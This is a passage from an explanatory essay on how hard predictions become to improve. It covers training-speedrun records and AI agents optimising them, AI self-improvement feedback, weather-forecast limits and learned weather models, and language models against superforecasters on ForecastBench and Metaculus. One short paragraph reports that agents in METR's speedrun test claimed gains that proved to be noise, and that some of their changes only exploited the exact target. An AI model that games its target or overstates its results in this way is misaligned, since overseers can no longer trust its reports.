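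As the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, each 1% improvement continued to take about 16 hours of work. If β had been 1, the effort per 1% would have doubled over that range. METR concludes that β was close to 0, but calls the evidence for stable effort very weak and doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The AI model's estimates of effort agreed poorly with what contestants remembered. For one record, the estimate was about 7 hours, while the contestant reported 40.

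Both contestants said in interviews that the remaining ideas were getting scarcer, but that their own tools and intuition had improved. This is another reason for caution, because the problem may have become harder at about the same rate as they became better at it. If so, a newcomer would now need more than 16 hours.

A faster run in this contest also doesn't produce a better predictor, because every record stops at the same loss. Some of the speed comes from using the chips more fully, which saves time without reducing the number of calculations. Two analyses that METR cites found that the number of calculations needed to train a model of this kind has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019.

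### AI agents that improve predictors

AI systems have begun to do some of this work. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) to lower a small language model's validation loss, which is its loss on text outside the training set. Each training run took about five minutes on one chip. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy said that he had not found these changes himself and that their gains did add up, though he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. Most were adjustments to settings. They included changes to the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a run, and a gain from that is probably luck.

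METR tested agents on the speedrun, where people had already done much more of the easy work. The agents started from record 78 with 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 per run. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported gains that turned out to be noise when METR repeated the measurements. The newer Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of their changes, which accounted for 50% to 60% of those gains. Some of the other changes worked only because they exploited the exact target.

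Up to a budget of about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, the agents achieved at least as much as METR would expect from people at the same cost. Above those budgets, people were the better investment. Both figures depend heavily on the uncertain estimate of human effort. METR did not test newer models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

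Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern by comparing an agent to a robot that picks apples with little effort but can reach only the lower branches. Suppose 100 improvements remain and the agent can find 30 of them. It finds those quickly, and running it again finds no more, but people can still work on the other 70. A more capable agent can then find some that the first could not. On this account, each new generation of AI produces a burst of progress followed by a plateau, unless it opens up enough improvements to make the next generation's burst larger.

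This qualifies Thorstad's remark that fishing-out is a feature of problems and not of agents, because how hard code is to improve depends partly on who is working on it. One researcher can find it nearly impossible to improve the same code that another improves at the usual rate of 16 hours per 1%.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing hardware. For that to happen, the product of three effects must exceed 1: the return to research (the ratio λ/β), the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from more efficient training.

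They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, so each point must increase research effort by roughly 15%.

To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower when Anthropic released it in February 2025. There was then no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.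 They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that each point now raises productivity more than it used to.

The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changed, the threshold would drop to about 9%, the same as the estimate. Something else probably would change, though, because a higher estimate of algorithmic progress usually goes with a lower estimate of what each doubling of efficiency adds to capability. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calculation as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

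Bottlenecks could also stop an acceleration after it starts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the cost of that process, the total cost only halves. Gundlach found that efficiency improved faster for large models, so some better methods may help only in larger training runs. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could then find improvements that it can't use.

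It may be hard to tell from the pace of progress alone whether AI research has passed the threshold where small improvements start to amplify each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the neutron factor in Fermi's reactor, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. According to the paper, amplification can start before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast without it, for instance when spending on chips is growing quickly.

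An acceleration might also be limited to narrow skills. An agent can easily improve training speed because it can test an idea in minutes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could rapidly get better at tasks like this, while abilities that depend on scarce real-world data improve much more slowly.

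## Weather forecasting: the long record of measured skill

Weather services keep better records of progress than AI laboratories do. They have forecast the same quantities every day for decades and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. One common score is the correlation between a map of forecast departures from the seasonal average and a map of the actual departures. A perfect forecast scores 1, and meteorologists usually count a forecast as useful if it scores at least 0.6. The useful horizon is the number of days ahead at which the score falls below 0.6.

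### About a day per decade

The useful range of weather forecasts is usually said to have grown by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast today is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. According to Penn State, by 2019 forecasts of day-to-day weather were reliable nine or ten days ahead in the middle latitudes, where most people live.

Computing resources grew enormously over the same period. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip rose about 32-fold per decade, and weather services also bought computers with many more chips. A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between cells in each short time step. Halving the horizontal spacing takes about eight times the computing, because the grid has four times as many cells and the time steps are half as long. Finer grids also bring diminishing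 returns in forecasts of large-scale weather, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). One reason is that errors grow quickly in the small features that a finer grid adds.

Satellites and other instruments supplied far more observations over these decades, but it is hard to say how much of the gain in skill came from them. A forecasting service estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining new observations with its latest short-range forecast. A better model therefore also improves the estimate from which the next forecast starts, and extracts more information from each observation.

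Progress doesn't seem to have stopped. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions and representations of small-scale processes. ECMWF reported a substantial increase in skill from a June 2023 upgrade, which included a finer grid for the ensemble. ECMWF (2025) reported clear improvements from another upgrade in November 2024, and ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a recent gain in medium-range skill as one of the most significant. But ECMWF is describing its own work, and these reports don't establish whether forecasts still gain a full day of useful range per decade.

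### What another day costs

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is no better than a guess. Suppose the error doubles every d days. If it starts at e₀, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀·2^(t/d)

If a forecast is useful until its error reaches E, the horizon is

H = d·log₂(E/e₀)

Halving the starting error therefore adds d days to the horizon, however long the horizon already is. The table shows how much the starting error must shrink to extend the horizon.

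| Doubling time (d) | For one more day | For ten more days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 times smaller | 1,024 times smaller |
| 1.5 days | 1.6 times smaller | about 100 times smaller |
| 5 days | 1.15 times smaller | 4 times smaller |

Making such cuts by adding observations can require a very large number of them. If observation errors are random and independent, averaging four times as many observations halves the error. With a doubling time of 1.5 days, each extra day of horizon then takes about 2.5 times as many observations, and ten extra days take about 10,000 times as many. A service with 1 million observations would need another 1.5 million for the first extra day and about 6.2 billion more for the tenth.

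The horizon is a logarithmic measure of skill, like a chess program's Elo rating. If a steady gain of a day per decade came entirely from better starting conditions, the starting error would have to fall by 37% every decade.

### Lorenz's finite limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the forecast horizon has a limit, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in the position of a thundercloud grows much faster than an error in the position of a storm system a thousand kilometres wide, and it then spreads to larger and larger features. If the doubling time were fixed, the horizon would have no limit, because a service could always add days by halving the starting error again.

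Suppose a weather service can observe all features down to a certain size, then improves its instruments to observe features half that size. The remaining errors are in smaller features, so they take longer to affect the large-scale weather. The extra time is roughly how long air takes to circulate once around a feature of the newly observed size. If smaller features circulate faster, each halving adds less time than the one before.

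How much less depends on how the wind's energy is divided among features of different sizes. Let k be 1 divided by the size of a feature, and suppose the energy at each k is proportional to k^(−p). The typical wind speed in features of that size is then proportional to k^((1−p)/2). Dividing size by speed gives a circulation time proportional to k^((p−3)/2), so each halving of size multiplies the time gained by

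2^((p−3)/2)

If p is 3, this factor is 1, and every halving adds the same amount of time. If p is 5/3, a value common in turbulent flows, the factor is 0.63. The table assumes that the first halving adds one day.

| Halvings of the smallest observed size | Total days gained if p = 3 | Total days gained if p = 5/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.68 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.70 |

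With p at 5/3, even perfect knowledge of everything except the smallest features would add only 2.7 days. *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2020) connects the growth of errors to this division of energy. In the observed atmosphere, p is about 3 for features the size of storm systems but lower for smaller ones. Better observations should therefore add days at a fairly steady rate at first, then fewer and fewer.

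The argument explains why there could be a limit, but Lorenz's simple model was not a good guide to its length. According to Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), critics later pointed out that the model left out friction and the way storms draw energy from temperature contrasts, and Lorenz came to accept the criticism. The familiar two-week figure comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, based on an early atmospheric model in which errors doubled every five days.

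### How long is the limit?

Researchers estimate the limit by running a modern model twice from almost identical starting conditions and measuring how long the two runs take to become as different as the weather on two randomly chosen days. This assumes that errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere.

The best-known estimate comes from *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), by the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues. They used ECMWF's operational model, with a 9-kilometre grid, and an American model with a 3-kilometre grid, and put the limit at about two weeks. Reliable forecasts already reached nine or ten days, so this left room for another four or five.

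Even those days would be hard to gain. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) says that forecasts could gain at most five days if starting errors fell to about 10% of their current size and the model were nearly perfect. A tenfold cut is about 3.3 halvings, so each halving would add about 1.5 days. At a rate of one day per decade, gaining five days would take 50 years.

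Other estimates are somewhat longer. Vonich and Hakim cite experiments with fine-grid models in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. They also cite a study in which ensemble averages kept some skill for about 23 days, because averaging removes details that have become unpredictable. The limit therefore depends partly on what is being forecast. Beyond that limit, even the best possible forecast for a particular day has about as much error as the seasonal average.

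A physical limit on forecasting doesn't determine how much it costs to improve forecasts before reaching it. If someone invented a cheap instrument that cut errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold, extending forecasts by another five days would cost little, and the limit would not change.

### Learned weather models

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have rivalled physical models. Developers usually train them on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. During training, a network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and the training process adjusts its weights to reduce the error. To forecast ten days ahead, the network uses each prediction as the input for the next.

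Learned models have beaten leading physical models on common scores for forecasts of up to ten days. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* that, once trained, the learned models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physical ones.

Training also takes fairly little compute. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, estimate that GraphCast, a leading model from 2023, took about 10²¹ FLOPs, or four weeks on 32 chips. That is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the largest Delphi language model. Their own model, with a simpler design, matched GraphCast using roughly a 17th of the compute (6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about six hours on 32 chips).

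A new method thus brought a sudden gain in a field where progress had been slow and expensive. But learned models also depend on the earlier work. ECMWF produced ERA5 by combining decades of observations with a physical model, and the cost of training GraphCast does not include that work.

The new models also have weaknesses that may not show up in average scores. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns. Forecasting a half-strength storm in both gives a lower expected squared error than picking one town, although neither will get a half-strength storm. Models trained on squared error therefore tend to produce forecasts that are too smooth. Developers have reduced this problem by training models to produce ensembles and scoring them with CRPS. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite studies in which learned models performed poorly on extreme weather without precedent in their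 training data.

Physical models are still in use and still improving. ECMWF now runs a learned ensemble alongside its physical one and has compared their continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS) for temperature forecasts from August 2025 to February 2026.

### Only one atmosphere to learn from

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five kinds of weather model under the same conditions. The loss on six-hour forecasts fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents from 0.34 to 0.51. Halving the loss took 3.9 times as much data for Aurora, which improved fastest, and 7.7 times as much for the design that improved slowest. The fits don't include a floor below which the loss cannot fall, so the true exponents for the error above that floor may be higher.

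For Aurora, ten times the data cut the loss by a factor of up to 3.2. Because the loss is a squared error, the typical error fell by a factor of up to about 1.8. If errors double every 1.5 days, that would extend the forecast horizon by at most about 1.3 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in the starting conditions would remain.

However, Yu and colleagues counted data again each time a model trained on it. The ERA5 record available to Subramanian and colleagues has about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022. Doubling it would take another four decades of weather. Successive hours are also very similar, so the record contains far fewer than 350,000 independent examples.

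Subramanian and colleagues found that this shortage already matters. Their models' loss fell steadily as compute rose a thousandfold, from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They then trained two larger models, with 5 and 37.5 times the maximum compute in that range. The loss of both levelled off above the value expected from the trend. The larger model had gone through the training data about 14 times and probably overfitted.

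Kim and colleagues had fixed a similar problem in language models by penalizing large weights much more heavily. For the larger weather model, stronger penalties narrowed the gap between training and test error but didn't bring the loss down to the predicted level. Another training recipe might work, and developers could add simulated weather from physical models to the training data. But with ERA5 and this recipe, more compute had begun to bring much smaller gains.

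### Thirty days in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test the two-week limit. They asked whether any starting conditions close to the recorded ones would have led to an accurate forecast a month ahead.

The researchers began with an ordinary GraphCast forecast and compared it with the actual weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the error. They adjusted the values slightly to reduce the error, reran the forecast, and repeated this many times, first using only the first two days of the forecast and gradually including later ones.

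They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these starting times, they extended the adjustments to cover 32 days. The adjusted forecasts then had about the same error on day 15 as ordinary forecasts had on day 5, and stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days.

The adjustments used the weather that the model was supposed to predict, so these were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim claim only that suitable starting conditions exist, which should be impossible if small errors destroy all skill within two weeks.

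The adjustments may have cancelled GraphCast's own mistakes instead of correcting errors in the starting conditions. Better starting conditions should also help other models, so Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another learned model, Pangu-Weather. The largest reduction in Pangu-Weather's error was 21%, on day 4, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all the adjusted values, which may explain part of the difference, but much of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

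Some evidence suggests that part of the correction was real. On average, the adjustments strengthened the large circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, and independent weather balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 underestimates this circulation. The method also worked about equally well with another reconstruction of past weather.

Vonich and Hakim weakened the original claim in a 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. A correction with only about 90,000 adjustable numbers reduced the error at ten days by 86%, about as much as changing the starting conditions did. A better fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong.

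Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting changes to the starting conditions only if they improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts too. Over ten days, these changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, while the reduction for Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. When they allowed a separate correction to GraphCast for each day, the fit improved further, which suggests that at least some of these methods were fitting chance details of the particular weather. They now say they are less certain that 30 days of skill in hindsight is evidence for a longer physical limit on forecasting.

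### The missing growth of small errors

GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for testing Lorenz's limit. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that learned models lacked the rapid growth of very small errors. Errors grew at about the same rate whatever their initial size, as in the simple doubling formula, which would wrongly imply that the horizon has no limit. In a sequel with the same main title, Selz and Craig (2026) tested more models and found none that reproduced the butterfly effect realistically. Some had fast initial growth and a limited horizon, but only because of numerical noise.

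Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce ensembles. In all of them, errors spread from small features to large ones over time, as they should. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, which combines a physical model with a learned one. The small-scale differences between its forecasts started out less than a tenth as large as those in ECMWF's ensemble, and they should have grown quickly but didn't. In the other three models, these differences started near their maximum, so the test is less informative about them. The test is also limited because all the forecasts began on the same day in June 2021.

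Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing rapid growth of small errors to the training data, which leave out small, fast features. They tested this with a simplified atmosphere of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than a network trained on everything. The second network reproduced the rapid error growth, which made its forecasts less accurate.

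Pangu-Weather has a similar trade-off across its four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shortened from 24 hours to 1, small errors grew more like they do in physical models, but the useful horizon dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of that drop may come from errors that accumulate with each step, since the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version. But in the simplified atmosphere, networks given only slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest steps, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

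This may help explain why learned models forecast so well. They can learn the average effect of small features on large-scale weather without simulating each feature, so they avoid the errors that grow in such a simulation.

Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with real weather, not with another run of GraphCast, so they suggest instead that small errors may affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought. That would be a strong argument if the adjustments had worked equally well in other models. But small errors do not grow fast in GraphCast, and the forecasts were fitted in hindsight, so the result is weak evidence against a limit that depends on fast-growing small errors.

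The missing error growth matters less for everyday forecasting. Selz and Craig's 2023 paper found that errors of today's size grow mostly realistically in learned models, because they already affect large weather features. The problem would matter more if observations became much better. Judging by a learned model, each further halving of the starting error would then extend the forecast by as many days as the last, whereas by Lorenz's argument it would add fewer.

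## Forecasting tournaments: language models against the best humans

Weather services work from physical equations and can check most of their forecasts within days. Without such equations, people who forecast elections, wars or company results combine past frequencies with news and judgement. Superforecasters do this most accurately. Since 2024, researchers have scored language models on the same kinds of question, providing a short record of how fast the models approached the accuracy of skilled people and whether their progress slowed as they got close.

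### How ForecastBench works

The main comparison with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from published data such as share prices, inflation expectations and counts of riots. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average over the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether the United States would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026. The two halves count equally in the overall score.

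Models released months apart answer different questions, and some questions are harder than others. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions it subtracts the market's own Brier score on the day the forecasts were due. If an event happened after the market gave it 80% and a model gave it 90%, the model's adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04, or −0.03. On dataset questions, a statistical model estimates how hard each question was and how good each forecaster is at the same time, using everyone's results. (The institute rescales the adjusted scores for publication, so they look like ordinary Brier scores.)

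The comparison relies on limited human data. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved, and those 57 determine half of their overall score. The score excludes the questions that take longest to resolve, so the comparison provides little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

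### From a clear gap to likely parity

Superforecasters were still clearly ahead of language models in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better and always answering 50% would give 0.25. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101. The paper estimates that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that continued, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Models had already passed the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

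GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison between them depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment.

The institute then let outside teams enter systems that used any tools they liked. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two of these systems, one from xAI and one from a company called Cassi, were 0.017 behind the superforecasters.

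By July the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's latest system, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table of dataset questions.

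A high p-value means only that the data don't show a clear difference between the two, which is more likely when there are few human forecasts to compare with. The institute says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that its comparison with the 2024 panel becomes less reliable over time. It has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published results from it by early October.

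Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The human score dates from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The panel's members also worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and randomised trials have found that teams outperform individuals. The benchmark uses the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question, which captures some of the advantage of a group but not what they might have gained from discussion. The best human teams may therefore still be ahead of an AI system that ties with the panel on ForecastBench.

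### Are the models copying the market?

The institute's standard prompt for market questions in this contest includes a recent market price, so a model can score well by repeating that price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts.

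Dominus, a pseudonymous writer who published the code for the analysis, calculated the score that copying would earn. Since March 2026 the institute has published scores as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
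| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Anyone who submits the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The price in the prompt scores worse than the later price because it is ten days old by the due date. The institute's models did little better than always answering 50% when they were given no price. Including the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they still did worse than if they had repeated it.

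These index values can't be compared across dates, because the index depends on the average difficulty of the overall question pool. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the questions in the pool had become harder.

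Dominus also tested 527 entries for an edge over the market. Of these, 442 were reliably worse than the market price, and none was reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of these had a real edge, each would have a 2.5% chance of passing an uncorrected test, so about two should pass by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were the only two that passed.

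Dominus gives the superforecasters and Cassi's system more credit than that suggests, because other people had named them before the analysis. This is a fair defence of the superforecasters, who were the standard of comparison from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard, probably on many of the same questions.

The test is also harder to pass than its summary suggests. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price each entrant received, but the test uses adjusted scores, which are relative to the price on the due date. That later price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the price in the prompt. A system could therefore improve on the price it received and still fail the test. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above the 70.9 that copying would earn,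 though some may have been lucky or looked up a newer price.

Withholding the market price is a better test of whether a system can forecast independently. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, withheld it from a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater, which they ran on 76 market questions from the superforecasters' 2024 round. They also blocked the system from opening the main prediction-market websites.

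| Information available | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither price nor news search | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone, with no language model | 0.096 |
| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Both | 0.075 |

With search but no market price, the system did better than the market, so that score can't come from copying the price. With both search and the price, it nearly matched the superforecasters' 0.074 on these questions. But the events had already happened, so a search could turn up an article that revealed the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results did so. Even a few leaks matter when the difference between two forecasters is only about 0.01.

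The market was harder to beat in a larger test. On 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology from a heavily traded market, the price scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126, where lower is better. Combining the two beat the price alone, so the system added something that traders had missed. Copying the market seems to explain much of the score of weaker models but only part of the score of the best systems.

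### Professionals and AI systems at Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters on new questions, so its human scores are never out of date. In spring 2026, ten professionals chosen for their past accuracy answered 99 questions that the AI systems also answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The AI team was the ten systems, out of 173, that had done best on other questions in the same contest. These systems had no access to the professionals' forecasts.

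For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the score is

100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. This is 100 times the difference in log loss. If the professionals gave an event 80% and the AI team gave it 65.5%, the AI team scores −20 when it happens. Metaculus reports five results so far.

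| Contest | AI team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The first four results show no improvement, even though developers released much better models during that year. The intervals are wide enough that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout. In the spring result the gap almost closed, and the professionals' remaining lead was small enough that it could be luck (p = 0.247). Good Judgment had cited the large leads of Metaculus's professionals as evidence against parity, but the spring result does not support that argument.

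Some of the change may come from the questions. The last interval is less than half as wide as the one before it, although the number of questions was nearly the same (99 and 93), so the two teams' scores must have differed much less from question to question. That could mean the AI systems had become far better, but easier questions would also bring the two teams' forecasts closer together.

Individual professionals were still ahead. Nine of the ten beat every AI system when Metaculus ranked them all separately on the shared questions.

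In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest with hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported. No AI system had won it before. The result fits Metaculus's February projection (2026) that AI would pass the site's general community by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027. But the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and with many AI systems competing, one may win by luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition matches.

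### Does progress slow near the human level?

AI scores show no sign yet of leveling off as they approach those of the best humans, as they should have if prediction became much harder to improve around that level. At an improvement rate of 0.016 a year, closing the 0.017 gap reported in January would have taken about 13 months. That gap was based on entries from about October 2025, and Cassi's May 2026 system closed most or all of it in about seven months.

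The apparent acceleration is weak evidence that progress sped up, because the number of entries grew and the best of many entries tends to be a lucky one. Scores that include market prices probably understate how fast the models themselves improved. On market questions, the best score improved by 0.015 a year among models that saw the price and by 0.036 among those that didn't. The price already gave older models a fairly good score, which left less room for newer ones to improve.

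By Forethought's estimates, the additional compute and better algorithms behind these gains were together equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute each year, or about 3.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Cunningham and colleagues estimated for training efficiency, the index should rise by about 16 points a year. Each ECI point would then correspond to a reduction of about 0.001 in the Brier score.

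Each further 0.016 reduction in Brier score takes twelve times as much compute, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms. At this rate, going from GPT-4's 0.131 to the superforecasters' 0.081 takes about three years and 2,400 times the effective compute.

But when the total score falls by the same amount each year, each fall removes a larger share of the remaining excess error, whatever the floor is. The table shows the share that one year's fall of 0.016 removes at the start and end of that range.

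| Assumed floor | Starting from 0.131 | Starting from 0.081 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 20% |
| 0.04 | 18% | 39% |
| 0.06 | 23% | 76% |

Measured this way, forecasting became easier to improve as models approached the human level, because the same twelvefold increase brought larger and larger proportional gains. This can't go on for long. If the floor is 0.06, a model that continued at the same pace would reach it 16 months after matching the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues warned that "the last mile might prove hardest". Nobody knows where the floor is, and Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* asks whether AI will level off near human accuracy or go far beyond it.

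When improvement on ForecastBench slows, that alone won't show that the models have stopped getting more capable. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use for the ECI, benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve and level off once a model's capability is far above the benchmark's difficulty. A plateau on ForecastBench could therefore occur because many of its market questions are nearly settled when forecasters see them. In August 2026, about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

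### What search adds

Much of the recent improvement came from the software around the model, which controls what the model reads and how many times it answers. Through early 2025, simple systems that gave one standard prompt to a leading model often ranked near the top of Metaculus's contests. The best such system came second out of 96 in spring 2025, but 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

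News is the most obvious input to add, because a language model's knowledge stops before its release. Earlier studies had found that search barely helped, but Alur and colleagues found that the method mattered. Their system scored 0.1230 on the 2024 ForecastBench questions with no search. It scored 0.1217 when it wrote three queries in advance and read the results from one search service, and 0.1140 when it used a better service and could choose each query after reading earlier results.

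News lowers the floor, as the barometer does in the rain example. But the forecaster also has to find the relevant article and judge what it implies, so part of the gain depends on the model's skill, and a stronger model may get more from the same search engine. At Metaculus, no search provider was clearly better than the others when the model stayed the same.

A model can also lose track of what it has read. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a system called BLF in which the model updates a summary after each new search result, recording its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, this raised the overall Brier Index by 3.0 points with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with a smaller Gemini model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the index fell by 0.4 points, which may be chance.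 Such aids can be useless to a model that already keeps track of evidence well, so the gains from them may shrink as models improve.

Murphy also compared BLF with a rule that used no language model. The rule used the market price as its forecast on market questions and past frequencies on dataset questions. It scored 69.9 on the Brier Index, compared with 73.3 for BLF, 70.8 for an earlier Cassi system and 70.5 for a Grok entry that covered half the questions. BLF was the only system reliably better than the rule overall. Its advantage came mainly from dataset questions, and on market questions it was not reliably better than the market price.

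### Repeating and combining forecasts

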